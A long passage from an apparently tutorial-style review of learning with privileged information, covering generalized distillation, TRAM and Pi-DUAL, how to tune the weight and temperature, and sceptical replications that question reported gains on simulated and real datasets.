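$$\lambda^*=\frac{\sum_i (f_{1,i}-f_{0,i})(y_i-f_{0,i})}{\sum_i (f_{1,i}-f_{0,i})^2}.$$

Suppose four validation examples have labels 1, 0, 1 and 0. The hard-label model predicts 0.6, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3, and the soft-target model predicts 0.7, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3. The numerator is 0.04 + 0.05 − 0.02 + 0 = 0.07 and the denominator is 0.06, so λ* is about 1.17. If the third label were 0 instead of 1, λ* would be 4.5, so although the formula is exact for the validation set, its result is only as reliable as that set.

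For neural networks, the formula is only an approximation. When Borup and Andersen used it to train a large image network on CIFAR-10, the network did about as well as one trained with the best of ten fixed weights. For one round of distillation, using the formula took three training runs, while searching over the ten weights took eleven.

The derivation doesn't depend on where the soft targets come from, so it also covers a teacher that sees z, as long as the student is a linear method of this kind. Both $f_0$ and $f_1$ take only x as input, so a hospital could train the two models once, choose λ on validation patients and use the blend of their predictions without needing a report.

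Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression*, blend predictions when the teacher's training data is no longer available but new unlabeled inputs are. They train a student on the teacher's predictions for the new inputs, then use a weighted combination of the two models' predictions. If the teacher's mean squared error is 1.00, the student's is 1.10 and the average product of their errors is 0.90, the best weight on the student is (1.00 − 0.90)/(1.00 + 1.10 − 1.80), or one third. The combination has a mean squared error of about 0.97, so adding a student that is worse than the teacher can still reduce the error.

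For ridge regression, Dang and colleagues prove that the best blend beats the teacher for almost every choice of penalties. The best weight may be negative or above 1. A small labelled set is enough to estimate it, but no amount of unlabelled data is, because the weight depends on the errors. Their blend includes the teacher, so it doesn't work if the teacher needs z to predict. The blend of $f_0$ and $f_1$ avoids this problem.

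### How to tune λ and T

A sensible search starts with λ = 0, 0.5 and 1. Values above 1 are worth trying only if there is reason to think many labels are wrong, and values between 0 and 0.5 only if the teacher sees only z or is weak. Recording the size of the two loss terms also helps. If one is 20 times the other, the grid covers a much narrower range than it seems to, and the useful values of λ may be far below 0.5.

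T = 1 is a reasonable starting point, with higher values if the teacher is almost certain of every answer. T can also distort the student's output probabilities, and it changes how strongly a given λ acts, so T and λ need tuning together.

The most common mistake is probably to give the student more attempts than the baseline. Three values of λ and four of T make 12 students. If all 12 were only as good as the baseline, and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of two points, the best score would be about 3.3 points above the true accuracy on average, which is more than many of the gains that papers report. The baseline should get a similar number of attempts, for example with different penalties or stopping times. Repeated runs with different random starting weights will show the size of the random error.

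The data used to choose λ also have to be separate from the data used to measure the result, with related examples, such as those from the same player or patient, kept on the same side of the split. With 25 players, nested cross-validation sets aside five for testing, chooses λ by cross-validation on the other 20, trains a student with that λ and tests it once, then repeats this for each group of five. With four inner folds and three values of λ, this takes 65 student runs instead of 15. Each split also needs a new teacher, because a teacher trained on the test players' labels would pass them on to the student.

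When the dataset is small, it is better if the teacher hasn't trained on the examples it provides soft targets for. Busbridge and colleagues trained their teachers and students on different parts of the data. Someone with little data can split it into folds and produce each fold's soft targets with a teacher trained on the other folds.

If all of this is impractical, it is better to fix λ before seeing any results. Yang and colleagues used λ = 0.5 in all their main comparisons on public data, so none of those gains came from choosing λ. However, they picked the best of 100 training epochs by its score on the test data, which raises every method's score, especially for methods whose scores fluctuate most between epochs.

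## Which kinds of extra information help the student?

A well-chosen λ doesn't help if the teacher has the wrong kind of extra information. Lopez-Paz and colleagues compared four kinds in simulations where they controlled how x, z and y were related. Two kinds brought the student's accuracy close to the best possible, and the other two barely improved it.

### Four simulated signals

The teacher, which saw only z, and the student were both logistic regressions. They learned from 200 examples with 50 regular features. The student trained only on the teacher's predictions (λ = 1, T = 1). Lopez-Paz and colleagues tested every model on 10,000 new examples and averaged the results over 100 repeats. A list of random coefficients, α, determined the labels in all four simulations:

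- Distance to the boundary: z is the score α·x, and the label is 1 if z plus some random noise is positive.
- Clean features: z is a set of 50 features, and x is a copy of them with an equal amount of noise on top. The label is 1 if α·z is positive.
- Fixed relevant features: the label depends on only three of the 50 features, the same three for every example, and z contains just those three.
- Changing relevant features: the label again depends on three features, but on a new random three for each example.

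The table gives accuracies in percent. The last column is the accuracy of the best linear rule that uses only x, and this accuracy is derived from the formulas that generate the data.

| Privileged information | Teacher | No-privilege baseline | Student | Best linear rule on x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the boundary | 96 | 88 | 95 | 95.5 |
| Clean features | 90 | 68 | 70 | 75 |
| Fixed relevant features | 98 | 89 | 97 | 100 |
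| Changing relevant features | 96 | 55 | 56 | about 57 |

In the distance simulation, the teacher's score is a multiple of α·x, so the student can recover the boundary from the soft targets, as in the earlier regression example, where the teacher had one number to estimate. When the relevant features are fixed, the teacher has three coefficients to learn, and the student can learn from its soft targets that the other 47 features don't matter.

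The teacher's soft targets help the student only if the teacher's predicted probabilities stay short of 0 and 1. The labels in the fixed-features simulation contain no noise, so without a penalty on the teacher's weights, these probabilities would eventually approach 0 or 1 on every training example, and the soft targets would add nothing to the hard labels.

Most of the gain in the distance simulation came from showing the student where the boundary is, which takes many examples to work out from yes-or-no labels. Lopez-Paz and colleagues describe the simulation as evidence that distillation can detect wrong labels, but these were a small part of the baseline's problem, since the noise flips only about 4.5% of labels. The fixed-features simulation has no wrong labels, and its baseline scored 89%, compared with 88% in the distance simulation. The two baselines are comparable because a rule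 with three relevant features is just as hard for ordinary logistic regression to learn as one with 50.

With clean features, the baseline was also about seven points below the best rule on x, but the student gained only two points, which Lopez-Paz and colleagues don't consider statistically significant. Half of the variance in the teacher's score comes from differences between z and x, which the student can't observe. Even if the teacher had known α perfectly and given the student the exact score α·z for every example, and the student had fitted these scores by least squares, it would have reached only about 71%, because it would have had only 200 examples to average out the half it couldn't observe.

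When the relevant features change from example to example, nothing in x indicates which three count. The simulation picks them at random, and even the best possible rule of any kind would be only slightly better than the linear one. Lopez-Paz and colleagues compare this z to a box drawn around the object in a photograph. The comparison is imperfect because a photograph shows where the object is, so a flexible student could learn to find it.

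### Does it matter what causes what?

Lopez-Paz and colleagues explain these results with a causal argument. If x causes y, the distribution of x should contain no information about how x produces y. Knowing which doses of a drug are common does not help predict what a given dose does. If y causes x, as when cancer changes how tissue looks, the distribution of x may well be informative, because images of the tissue may fall into two clusters. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) concludes from this that unlabelled examples should be useless when x causes y.

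*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) tested this on regression datasets. Unlabelled examples reduced the error on all seven datasets where y caused some of the features or shared a cause with them (p = 0.016, the lowest value the test can give for seven datasets). They usually helped little on the nine datasets where x caused y (p = 0.65). This is decent evidence, although someone had to judge the direction of causation for each dataset, and none of the experiments involved privileged information.

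Lopez-Paz and colleagues extend the argument to the extra information z. If z only adds information about the distribution of x, a teacher should help only when y causes x, but if z adds information about how y depends on x, the teacher should help whichever causes the other. They say that x causes y in all four simulations, and that the clean features failed because they added nothing about how y depends on x.

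The clean-features simulation doesn't support this. In it, the clean features, z, cause both x and y, and x doesn't cause y. This is one of the situations where the 2012 paper expects unlabelled data to be useful. The clean features also contain a lot of information about the rule, because the best rule on x uses the same coefficients, α, as the rule on z. The teacher scored 90%, so it had learned α fairly well. Applying its coefficients directly to the noisy features would have scored about 73%, close to the limit of 75%. Generalized distillation with 200 examples didn't pass this useful knowledge on to the student.

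The changing-features simulation is another exception, as Lopez-Paz and colleagues acknowledge. Its z adds information about the labels, but the student gains nothing. In none of the four simulations does y cause x, so they never tested the prediction about that case. The causal direction is probably best treated as a hint, because what a student learns depends only on the statistical relationship between x, z and y, and that relationship can be the same whichever one is the cause.

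Clean features can also help. In another experiment by Lopez-Paz and colleagues, z was a handwritten digit at 28 by 28 pixels and x was the same digit at 7 by 7. The student was significantly more accurate than the baseline with 300 training images, but the benefit was smaller with 500. Shrinking a digit preserves most of its shape, so the student's input still contains much of what the teacher uses. Because the paper reports test accuracy for many combinations of λ and T, the best results probably overstate the method's benefit.

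### Privileged features in search ranking

Yang and colleagues compared teachers on three public collections of search queries (Yahoo, Istella and Web30k). Each query comes with a list of documents rated from 0 to 4 for relevance. To imitate real search clicks, they converted the ratings into random yes-or-no labels. A document rated 4 had a 4% chance of a positive label, and one rated 3 had less than a 0.1% chance. They used the features that correlated most strongly with the label as z (200 of 700 on Yahoo, 50 of 220 on Istella and 40 of 136 on Web30k) and the rest as x.

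The main score, NDCG@8, measures how well a model ranks the top eight documents. A positive document adds 1 to the total in first place, 0.5 in third and 0.32 in eighth. The score is this total divided by the total for the best possible ranking, so 1 is perfect. Each figure is an average of five runs with λ = 0.5.

| | Yahoo | Istella | Web30k |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-privilege baseline | 0.517 | 0.402 | 0.241 |
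| Self-distillation | 0.522 (+1.0%) | 0.402 (0.0%) | 0.241 (0.0%) |
| Teacher that sees only z | 0.605 | 0.364 | 0.174 |
| Its student | 0.557 (+7.7%) | 0.380 (−5.4%) | 0.205 (−15.0%) |
| Teacher that sees x and z | 0.613 | 0.424 | 0.249 |
| Its student | 0.566 (+9.5%) | 0.417 (+3.7%) | 0.252 (+4.5%) |

On Istella and Web30k, the z-only teacher ranked documents worse than the baseline did, even though z contained the individually most predictive features, and its student also ranked poorly as a result. On Yahoo, z was nearly sufficient, so the z-only teacher did almost as well as the full teacher, which used all the features. The pattern was the same with a loss function that compares documents in pairs, except that on Yahoo the z-only teacher's student scored about the same as the full teacher's student (0.586 and 0.585).

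Self-distillation added at most 1% to the main score, so nearly all of the gain from the teacher that used both x and z came from the privileged features. On Web30k the gain was 0.011 and the standard deviation between runs was about 0.005, so its size is less certain than on the other two datasets.

The gain also depended on treating queries with no positive label as unlabelled. When Yang and colleagues instead counted every document in these queries as a negative example, the student's score on Yahoo for the top 16 documents fell from 0.592 to 0.547. This is below the baseline's 0.557, so the privileged features no longer gave any benefit.

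They made positive labels rarer by raising the threshold that a document had to pass to get one. As they did so, the student's advantage grew over both the baseline and self-distillation. The earlier variance formula predicts this, since there are fewer labelled examples and more unlabelled ones. But the threshold also changes how random the labels are. At the lowest setting, even a document with a rating of 1 has a 92% chance of a positive label, while at the highest setting the best documents usually don't get one. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of rare and noisy labels, both of which should favour the teacher.

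### When a more predictive signal makes a worse student

The signal that best predicts y may not help the student most. Yang and colleagues gave the student all the original features and created a single artificial z from the same random draw as the label, but with its own threshold. When the two thresholds were equal, z was identical to the label. As they made z more predictive, the student's ranking first improved and then got worse.

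The way z was built suggests why. The label's threshold was 4.8. If the threshold for z is 4.0, half of the documents with the top rating have z = 1, while only 4% have a positive label. Every document with a positive label also has z = 1. The teacher therefore gives a raised score to about 13 times as many top-rated documents as the labels pick out, and the student has that many more examples of what a relevant document looks like. If z is the label itself, the teacher repeats the label, so it gives a score near zero to every document in the queries without a positive label, including excellent documents that missed a positive label only by chance.

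Yang and colleagues explain the decline in similar terms. They believe that a very predictive z accounts even for the noise in y, which makes the teacher's predictions vary a lot. For an ideal teacher that predicts p = p(y = 1 | x, z), the point can be made exact:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)=\mathrm{Var}(p\mid x)+\mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\mid x\big].$$

The left side is the noise in the hard label given the student's inputs. The first term on the right is the noise remaining in the soft target, and the second is the noise the teacher removes. The better z predicts y, the closer p gets to 0 or 1 and the less noise the teacher removes.

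In the group of biopsy images that look alike, half are cancerous, so the variance of the label is 0.25. The table shows what happens when the oncologist's report splits the group into halves with different cancer rates.

| Cancer rates in the two halves | Noise left in the soft target | Share of label noise removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 100% |
| 60% and 40% | 0.01 | 96% |
| 90% and 10% | 0.16 | 36% |
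| 100% and 0% | 0.25 | 0% |

The top row looks best only because the calculation assumes an ideal teacher. A real teacher has to learn its predictions from the same hard labels as the baseline, and a report unrelated to the diagnosis would not make that easier. A useful z has to help the teacher learn without recording the chance factors that determined individual labels.

Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in Amazon's search logs. The task was to rank products by how likely a customer was to buy them, given the search text and the product's title. The privileged signals were the product's position on the page and whether the customer clicked on it or added it to the cart. The scores are NDCG@8 divided by the baseline's.

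| Privileged signal | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| None (self-distillation) | 1.000 | 1.028 |
| Position on the page | 1.182 | 1.078 |
| Click | 2.121 | 1.082 |
| Add to cart | 2.292 | 1.073 |
| All three, one teacher each | – | 1.112 |

Yang and colleagues emphasise that the add-to-cart teacher was the best but did not produce the best student. The difference between students, 1.082 against 1.073, is small and has no error bars, so it may be chance. It is more convincing that all three students ended up 7% to 8% ahead of the baseline, even though the click and add-to-cart teachers more than doubled its score and the position teacher improved it by 18%. Self-distillation alone gave almost three of those percentage points.

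Position may do so well because people buy more of whatever is at the top of the page, and a teacher that knows the position can discount this effect. Averaging the three teachers' losses produced the best student, which suggests that the signals help in partly different ways. A model trained without distillation, first to predict clicks and then purchases, scored 1.077, about the same as the distilled students.

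In research on language models, *VC-OPD* (2026) and *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) also found that a teacher's score with the extra information does not reliably predict how much the student will gain. The first paper compared four kinds of hint about images, and the second compared 16 kinds of signal.

### Signals that describe mistakes

In *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Collier and colleagues (2023) studied annotator data as privileged information on four image datasets with many wrong labels. Humans labelled three of them, and the least accurate of these, CIFAR-10H, had only 35% of its labels right. Neural networks labelled the fourth, ImageNet-PI, and z included the networks' confidence and general accuracy.

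They compared two methods. The first distills from a teacher that sees both x and z. The second, proposed by Collier and colleagues, uses a network with a shared body and two outputs, only one of which sees z. Only the errors of the output that sees z train the body, and only the other output is deployed. They also replaced the real signal with the recorded label itself to test the case where z is as predictive as possible. The table gives accuracy in percent on images with correct labels.

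| | CIFAR-10H | CIFAR-10N | CIFAR-100N | ImageNet-PI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-privilege baseline | 55.0 | 80.6 | 60.4 | 47.7 |
| Self-distillation | 47.9 | 80.4 | 60.6 | 50.2 |
| Distillation, real signal | 45.4 | 80.2 | 61.1 | 51.0 |
| Distillation, recorded label as z | 44.5 | 80.7 | 60.5 | 39.0 |
| Two outputs, real signal | 64.9 | 80.5 | 59.7 | 53.3 |
| Two outputs, recorded label as z | 38.3 | 48.9 | 34.9 | 41.0 |

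Distillation with the real signal never differed much from self-distillation, and on CIFAR-10H it performed well below the baseline. This is probably because the teacher learns to predict the recorded label, and z here describes the errors in those labels, so the teacher reproduces them. If a careless annotator labels cats as dogs, a teacher that knows who the annotator was will also predict "dog". In the distance simulation, z described the right answer, so the teacher's targets were cleaner than the labels.

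The two-output network uses the same information in the opposite way. If the annotator's identity is enough to explain a wrong label, the body of the network doesn't have to learn an explanation from the image. This worked well on CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-PI, but it failed badly when z was the recorded label. The output with z could then predict every label, right or wrong, from z alone, so the body learned almost nothing about images. The network's best results came from an artificial signal that revealed the recorded label only for the mislabelled images. With this signal it reached 67.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10H, compared with 48.2% for distillation.

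The earlier results on label noise suggested that a high λ is reasonable when z helps to identify wrong labels. These experiments give little support to that idea for a teacher that takes both x and z as input. The teacher could be used to predict the label a reliable annotator would have given each image, regardless of who labelled it, but Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues didn't try this. They leave open which signal is best for distillation.

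### Can the student reach it?

Before training a student, it helps to check how much of the teacher's knowledge is also available in the student's input, x. Xue, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Modality Focusing Hypothesis*, tested the effect of this overlap by extending the Lopez-Paz simulations. Their teacher and student had different inputs with some features in common. When a quarter of the features that decided the label were common to both, a teacher with all of its features scored 89.7%, but its student scored 59.5%, barely above the baseline's 59.3%. Restricting the teacher to the common features lowered its accuracy to 64.8% but raised its student's to 61.0%. When half of the features that decided the label were common, the student gained 0.2 points from the teacher with all of its features and 2.6 from the restricted teacher.

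They found something similar with photographs of rooms. The task was to label every pixel, with the colour image as x and a depth map as z. Training the teacher on both kinds of image, so that it had to rely on what they share, barely changed its own score but raised the student's from 46.9% to 47.9%, compared with a baseline of 46.4%. But self-distillation on the colour images reached 48.0%, so it isn't clear that the depth maps added anything.

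One can measure reachability by training a model on x to predict the teacher's soft targets and testing it on new examples. If it predicts them no better than it predicts the hard labels, the teacher is probably not giving the student an easier target. Xie, Xu and Sanguinetti (2025) propose a more formal version in *Information-Theoretic Criteria for Knowledge Distillation in Multimodal Learning*. They expect distillation to help if the teacher's and student's internal representations share more information with each other than the student's representation shares with the label. They prove this for linear models with normally distributed data when the teacher's weight is small.

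One experiment tested the criterion with plain handwritten digits as z and the same kind of digits on photographic backgrounds as x. Blurring the teacher's images reduced the shared information. At T = 3, the student gained 3.2 points with no blur and 1.6 with moderate blur, which only just satisfied the criterion. With slightly more blur, the criterion narrowly failed and the student lost 17.6 points. Such a sudden drop is hard to attribute to a tiny change in shared information. Heavy blur presumably also made the teacher misclassify many digits, which would hurt any student.

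The criterion also doesn't account for the direction of the relationship. The invented online shop from earlier passes easily, because price and visit length share 0.28 bits of information, while price and purchase share only 0.016. Yet its z-only teacher misled the student. Grouping the examples by a feature in x and comparing the average soft target with the average label in each group would have revealed the problem. In the shop, the average soft target for cheap items would have been well below their true purchase rate.

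Whether a student can recover a signal can depend on how much of the input it can use. Ding and Akoglu tested three signals of increasing strength on a model that finds outliers in tables. The weakest was a set of summary statistics, the next was the means and variances of the clusters that generated the table, and the strongest also included the parameters of each point's own cluster. Stronger signals made training faster, but the models given cluster parameters also had them at test time, so this comparison shows only how much each signal could help. For the middle signal, they also trained a model to reconstruct the parameters from the table, and it did about as well as the one given them at test time. The points in a table show roughly where its clusters are, so the student could recover most of the signal.

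Whether the student can reach the teacher's targets can also vary between examples. *Learning from the Future* (2026), a method for recommending items, withholds soft targets that the student can't yet justify from its own inputs and reconsiders them as training continues.

### Does it clean up y, or copy it?

A reachable signal can still add nothing if the teacher's predictions are no better than the labels. The most direct test is to compare both with carefully checked answers on a small set of examples. If the teacher is closer to the checked answers, imitating it will correct some of the labels' mistakes. A teacher in the distance simulation would pass easily, but one that has learned the habits of careless annotators would not. Without checked answers, it helps to ask whether z describes the case itself, as an expert's report does, or the process that produced the label.

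If a signal is too close to y, the teacher can be implausibly accurate on recorded labels it hasn't trained on. In the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, about 60% of the recorded labels are correct, so a teacher that agreed with 90% of new ones would have to be predicting mistakes as well. Near-perfect accuracy would also be a warning sign in an online shop, where nobody can know for certain what a customer will buy. A weaker version of the signal may then work better. The shop could use clicks instead of additions to the cart, or record only that a customer showed some interest. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that the weaker signal would do the student little harm, even if it made the teacher much worse.

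## Do the reported gains survive controls?

Provodin and colleagues make the strongest sceptical case, arguing that many reported gains from privileged information have other causes, such as too little training or a change of architecture. Serra-Toro and colleagues had raised a similar doubt about SVM+ when they replaced z with random features. Provodin and colleagues examined two newer methods, generalized distillation and TRAM, a network with shared weights. They reran experiments from the papers that introduced these methods, then tried both on four real datasets and found no gain on any.

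### What the 2015 experiments reported

Besides their four simulations, Lopez-Paz and colleagues tested generalized distillation on three real datasets. They used the same small network throughout, with two hidden layers of 20 units.

On MNIST, where the student saw a shrunken copy of each digit, it beat the baseline with 300 training images. On CIFAR-10, where it saw a noisy photograph, it improved only when it also trained on soft targets for the unlabelled images.

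The third dataset, SARCOS, describes a robot arm with seven joints. The task was to predict the torque (turning force) at each joint from 21 numerical features, and z was the torque at the other six joints. With 300 training examples and a well-chosen temperature, the student's squared error matched the teacher's.

Provodin and colleagues reran MNIST, SARCOS and the two simulations in which the student had clearly gained. They didn't rerun CIFAR-10, the one experiment whose gain came from unlabelled examples.

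### More data and longer training

In one of the two simulations, z was the distance to the boundary, and in the other it was the three features that determine the label. The original experiments used 200 training examples, and Provodin and colleagues added more. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training examples | Distance: baseline | Distance: student | Relevant features: baseline | Relevant features: student |
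|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 87 | 95 | 84 | 96 |
| 500 | 92 | 95 | 92 | 97 |
| 1,000 | 94 | 95 | 95 | 97 |
| 2,000 | 95 | 95 | 96 | 97 |
| 5,000 | – | – | 97 | 97 |

In the distance simulation, the gain falls from 8 points at 200 examples to nothing at 2,000. In the relevant-features simulation, it falls from 12 points to nothing at 5,000.

These results limit the claim without refuting it. In both simulations the student with 200 examples is as accurate as the baseline with 2,000, so the teacher replaces about 1,800 labels. The theory predicts that this advantage will fade as the baseline gets more data and its error shrinks, and Lopez-Paz and colleagues wrote that a teacher helps most when data are scarce. A hospital with a few hundred labelled biopsies may be in the situation shown in the table's first row. The more serious objection from Provodin and colleagues is that z in these simulations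 gives almost perfect information about the distance to the boundary, which a real source is unlikely to provide.

The MNIST result depended on when training stopped. The original experiment ran for 50 epochs (passes through the training data). Provodin and colleagues reproduced the gain at about 50 epochs, but the baseline had not finished learning, and the gain quickly disappeared when they trained all the models for longer. Distillation didn't save computation either, because the student needs a teacher that has already trained for 50 epochs, which makes 100 in total. Faster training could be useful if a teacher already exists, but that is a different benefit from higher accuracy.

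### A teacher that always answers zero

The SARCOS gain came from a quirk in the code, which divided the teacher's prediction by the temperature T. The predicted torque is a number, so there is no softmax for the temperature to soften.

With squared error, the student minimizes its loss by predicting (1 − λ)y + λs, where s is the teacher's target. Suppose the true torque is 8, the teacher predicts it perfectly, T = 10 and λ = 0.5. The teacher's target becomes 8/10 = 0.8, so the student learns to predict 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 4.4, about half the right answer. Raising T or λ pulls the student's prediction closer to zero, however good the teacher is.

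Provodin and colleagues then replaced the teacher with one that outputs zero for every example, and this gave the best student. The zeros shrink the student's targets, which probably helped because a network trained on 300 examples makes predictions that are too extreme. A penalty on large weights might have had the same effect. The experiment is therefore no evidence that the other six torques helped. Provodin and colleagues believe that the error was unintended. The usual comparison with a baseline could not have revealed it, because the student did outperform the baseline.

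### TRAM, with and without z

TRAM, short for "transfer and marginalize", is the two-output network that came up earlier in connection with wrong labels. Collier and colleagues designed it to pass on what z teaches through shared weights instead of soft targets. With φ for the shared body, g for the output head that sees z and h for the one that doesn't, training minimises

$$\ell\big(y,\, g(\phi(x), z)\big) + \ell\big(y,\, h(\phi(x))\big),$$

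but only the errors of g change the body, and the hospital keeps only φ and h.

Collier and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation in which 70% of the labels follow sin(2πx) with a little noise. The other 30% are random numbers between −1 and 1 given by an annotator, and z marks these labels. They trained one network with z and one without it on 2,500 examples for 10 epochs, then froze each network's body and fitted a linear output to it. The body trained with z fit the average label at each x nearly perfectly, while the one trained without z fit substantially worse.

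When Provodin and colleagues trained both networks for longer, the two reached the same curve, with no difference at any training-set size after 200 epochs. Neither recovered the true wave. The random labels average to zero, so the average label at x is 0.7 sin(2πx), and a head that trains on every label learns this flattened wave. Provodin and colleagues argue that a method that "explains away" noise should recover the full wave. The flattening would not matter if the task were only to predict whether the wave is above or below zero. However, in their classification version, with four kinds of corrupted label, TRAM again learned faster than the baseline but reached the same wrong curves.

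They then replaced z with zeros for every example, and TRAM performed as well as with the real z. In their version, the head that receives z has an extra hidden layer. The body therefore trains as part of a deeper network, which may be why it learns faster.

The zero test is convincing for the sine wave, but 2,500 examples are plenty for learning a curve in one variable, so z had little to add. The contents of z did matter in Collier and colleagues' test on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They relabelled the photographs with 16 pretrained networks and a 17th source that chose labels at random, which left 68% of the labels correct. The signal z was the identity of the labeller and the probability it gave to its label. The baseline scored 71.7%, TRAM with both signals 72.5%, and TRAM with the identity alone 72.0%. The standard deviation between runs was 0.2 points over 10 runs,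 so the gap between the two versions of TRAM is unlikely to be chance. Their architecture was essentially the same, so the gap must come from what z contained.

Provodin and colleagues cite a different ImageNet test in their favour. When Collier and colleagues cut the network to a quarter of its size, TRAM's advantage fell from 0.8 points to 0.3. Provodin and colleagues suggest that the full-size network was underfitted, which would have let TRAM's architecture help. But if so, the smaller network should have gained more, because it is more likely to underfit. Collier and colleagues explain the drop more plausibly, saying that a small network can't memorise the wrong labels, so protecting it from them helps less.

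Collier and colleagues report results that are more damaging to generalized distillation than the zero test. After tuning λ and T, they compared distillation from a teacher that sees z against self-distillation. Accuracies are in percent, and Civil Comments is a collection of online comments labeled for toxicity.

| | CIFAR-10H | ImageNet | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-privilege baseline | 67.0 | 71.7 | 97.8 |
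| Self-distillation | 70.1 | 72.6 | 97.8 |
| Student of a teacher with z | 70.2 | 72.7 | 97.8 |
| TRAM | 70.1 | 72.5 | 98.2 |
| Model with z, average z filled in at test time | 70.1 | 65.1 | 98.2 |

Without the self-distillation control, the 3-point gain on CIFAR-10H would have looked like a success for privileged information. Filling in the average z (last row) worked as well as TRAM on two of the datasets, but on ImageNet it was much worse than ignoring z.

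### Four real datasets

Provodin and colleagues also tested both methods on larger tables of data:

- Repeat Buyers contains activity logs from an online shop. The label is a purchase, and z is whether the user clicked on the item or added it to the cart.
- Heart Disease has about 260,000 survey responses. Medical data are x, and social and demographic facts such as age and income are z.
- NASA-NEO has about 90,000 records of asteroids, and the task is to predict which are hazardous.
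- Smoker or Drinker has medical records of about 900,000 people in Korea.

For the last two datasets, they used some of the original features as z. They trained on 70% of each dataset, tested on the rest and averaged 10 runs. The figures for the first two datasets are a rescaled measure of ranking quality, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The others are accuracies in percent.

| | Baseline | Distilled student | TRAM | Teacher (keeps z) |
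|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat Buyers | 63.13 | 62.88 | 62.89 | 73.23 |
| Heart Disease | 61.64 | 61.11 | 61.62 | 67.38 |
| NASA-NEO | 90.28 | 90.29 | 90.26 | 91.35 |
| Smoker or Drinker | 69.05 | 69.09 | 66.54 | 73.08 |

The teacher beats the baseline by 1 to 10 points on every dataset, so z is informative. The distilled student is within about half a point of the baseline every time, and TRAM is clearly worse on Smoker or Drinker. Judging by the spread between runs, the distilled student is unlikely to gain more than about 0.2 points on any of the four datasets. This is a good reason not to treat an accurate teacher as a sign that the student will improve.

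### How far the settings limit the conclusion

In this setup, the teacher saw both x and z, every example had a label, and T was 1. An earlier section showed that, under these conditions, least squares and unregularised logistic regression give a student identical to the baseline. Provodin and colleagues used two-layer networks with a penalty on large weights, so their student need not match the baseline exactly, but the result suggests there was little room for a difference.

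Setting λ = 1 is probably not the problem. The tuning evidence mostly favours a high λ, and they describe λ = 1 and T = 1 as their best settings. With λ = 0.5, the student's target would have been closer to the baseline's, so it seems unlikely that they missed a large gain there.

The lack of unlabelled examples probably matters much more. In the ranking experiments of Yang and colleagues, the student beat self-distillation on three public datasets and on Amazon's logs, and its lead grew as positive labels became rarer and more queries counted as unlabelled. Repeat Buyers and the Amazon logs are closely matched, since both concern purchases and include clicks and cart additions in z. The results may differ because Amazon's student learned from soft targets for the many queries without a purchase, or because it was a much larger model that read text. Neither study varied one of these factors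 while holding the other fixed on the same shop's data.

The large datasets also leave less room for z to help. With tens of thousands of examples or more, a two-layer network probably predicts nearly as well as x allows, and z can't raise that limit. The simulations by Provodin and colleagues vary the number of training examples, but the main real-data comparison doesn't. Rerunning the Heart Disease experiment with 500 responses instead of about 180,000 would have shown whether the student gains when labels are scarce.

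The choice of z is partly artificial as well. A clinic usually knows a patient's age, and the split of the asteroid features doesn't reflect what an astronomer would lack. Only Repeat Buyers uses signals that arrive after the prediction, and on that dataset the student scored slightly below the baseline.

Provodin and colleagues conclude that there is no solid evidence that privileged information works in realistic scenarios, although they say they haven't disproved it. Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that generalized distillation and TRAM are probably a waste of effort with plenty of labelled examples and a small network. Their experiments don't cover small real datasets, large pools of unlabelled examples, or images with many wrong labels.

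### Where z survives a control

The best evidence that z itself matters comes from datasets with many wrong labels. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues kept TRAM fixed and changed only z. On CIFAR-10N, TRAM scored 80.5% with the real annotator data, no better than the baseline, and 87.9% when z marked which labels were wrong. However, building that signal requires already knowing the right labels.

They also found that random numbers can help. When they added a different random vector to z for each image, TRAM's accuracy on CIFAR-10N rose from 80.5% to 83.9%. The vector identifies the image, so the head that sees z can memorise a wrong label without using the image itself. On this dataset, random numbers helped more than the real annotator data, which supports the sceptics' view that a gain over the baseline doesn't prove that z was informative.

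Wang, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues (2023), in *Pi-DUAL*, developed a method that addresses the flattened sine wave. TRAM's deployed head still trains on every label, including the wrong ones. Pi-DUAL combines two networks during training:

$$\big(1-\gamma(z)\big)\,f(x) + \gamma(z)\,e(z).$$

The network f sees only x, and e sees only z. The gate γ(z), which lies between 0 and 1, determines which of them must fit the label. If z suggests that a label is unreliable, the gate can assign it to e, and f is penalized little for disagreeing with it. After training, only f is needed. In the sine example, the gate could assign the random 30% of labels to e, which would let f learn the full wave.

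Pi-DUAL also gives each example a random identifier. In one control, Wang and colleagues removed the real z but kept the identifier, so the architecture stayed the same. The table gives percent accuracy on correctly labelled test images.

| | CIFAR-10H | CIFAR-10N | CIFAR-100N | ImageNet-PI, less noise | ImageNet-PI, more noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training labels that are right | 35 | 60 | 60 | 52 | 16 |
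| No-privilege baseline | 51.1 | 80.6 | 60.4 | 68.2 | 47.2 |
| Best other method without z | 51.3 | 86.6 | 64.0 | 69.4 | 51.9 |
| Pi-DUAL with random tags only | 53.5 | 83.7 | 61.8 | 68.4 | 47.0 |
| Pi-DUAL with real z and tags | 71.3 | 84.9 | 64.2 | 71.6 | 62.1 |

On CIFAR-10H and the noisier ImageNet-PI, the real z adds 18 and 15 points to the same architecture, gains too large to be chance or a side effect of the design. On CIFAR-10N, most of the improvement over the baseline comes from the tags and the architecture, and a method that never uses z outperforms Pi-DUAL. The quality of z explains the difference, because CIFAR-10H records who labelled each image and how long it took, while CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N provide only averages over batches of images, which can't identify the wrong labels within a batch.

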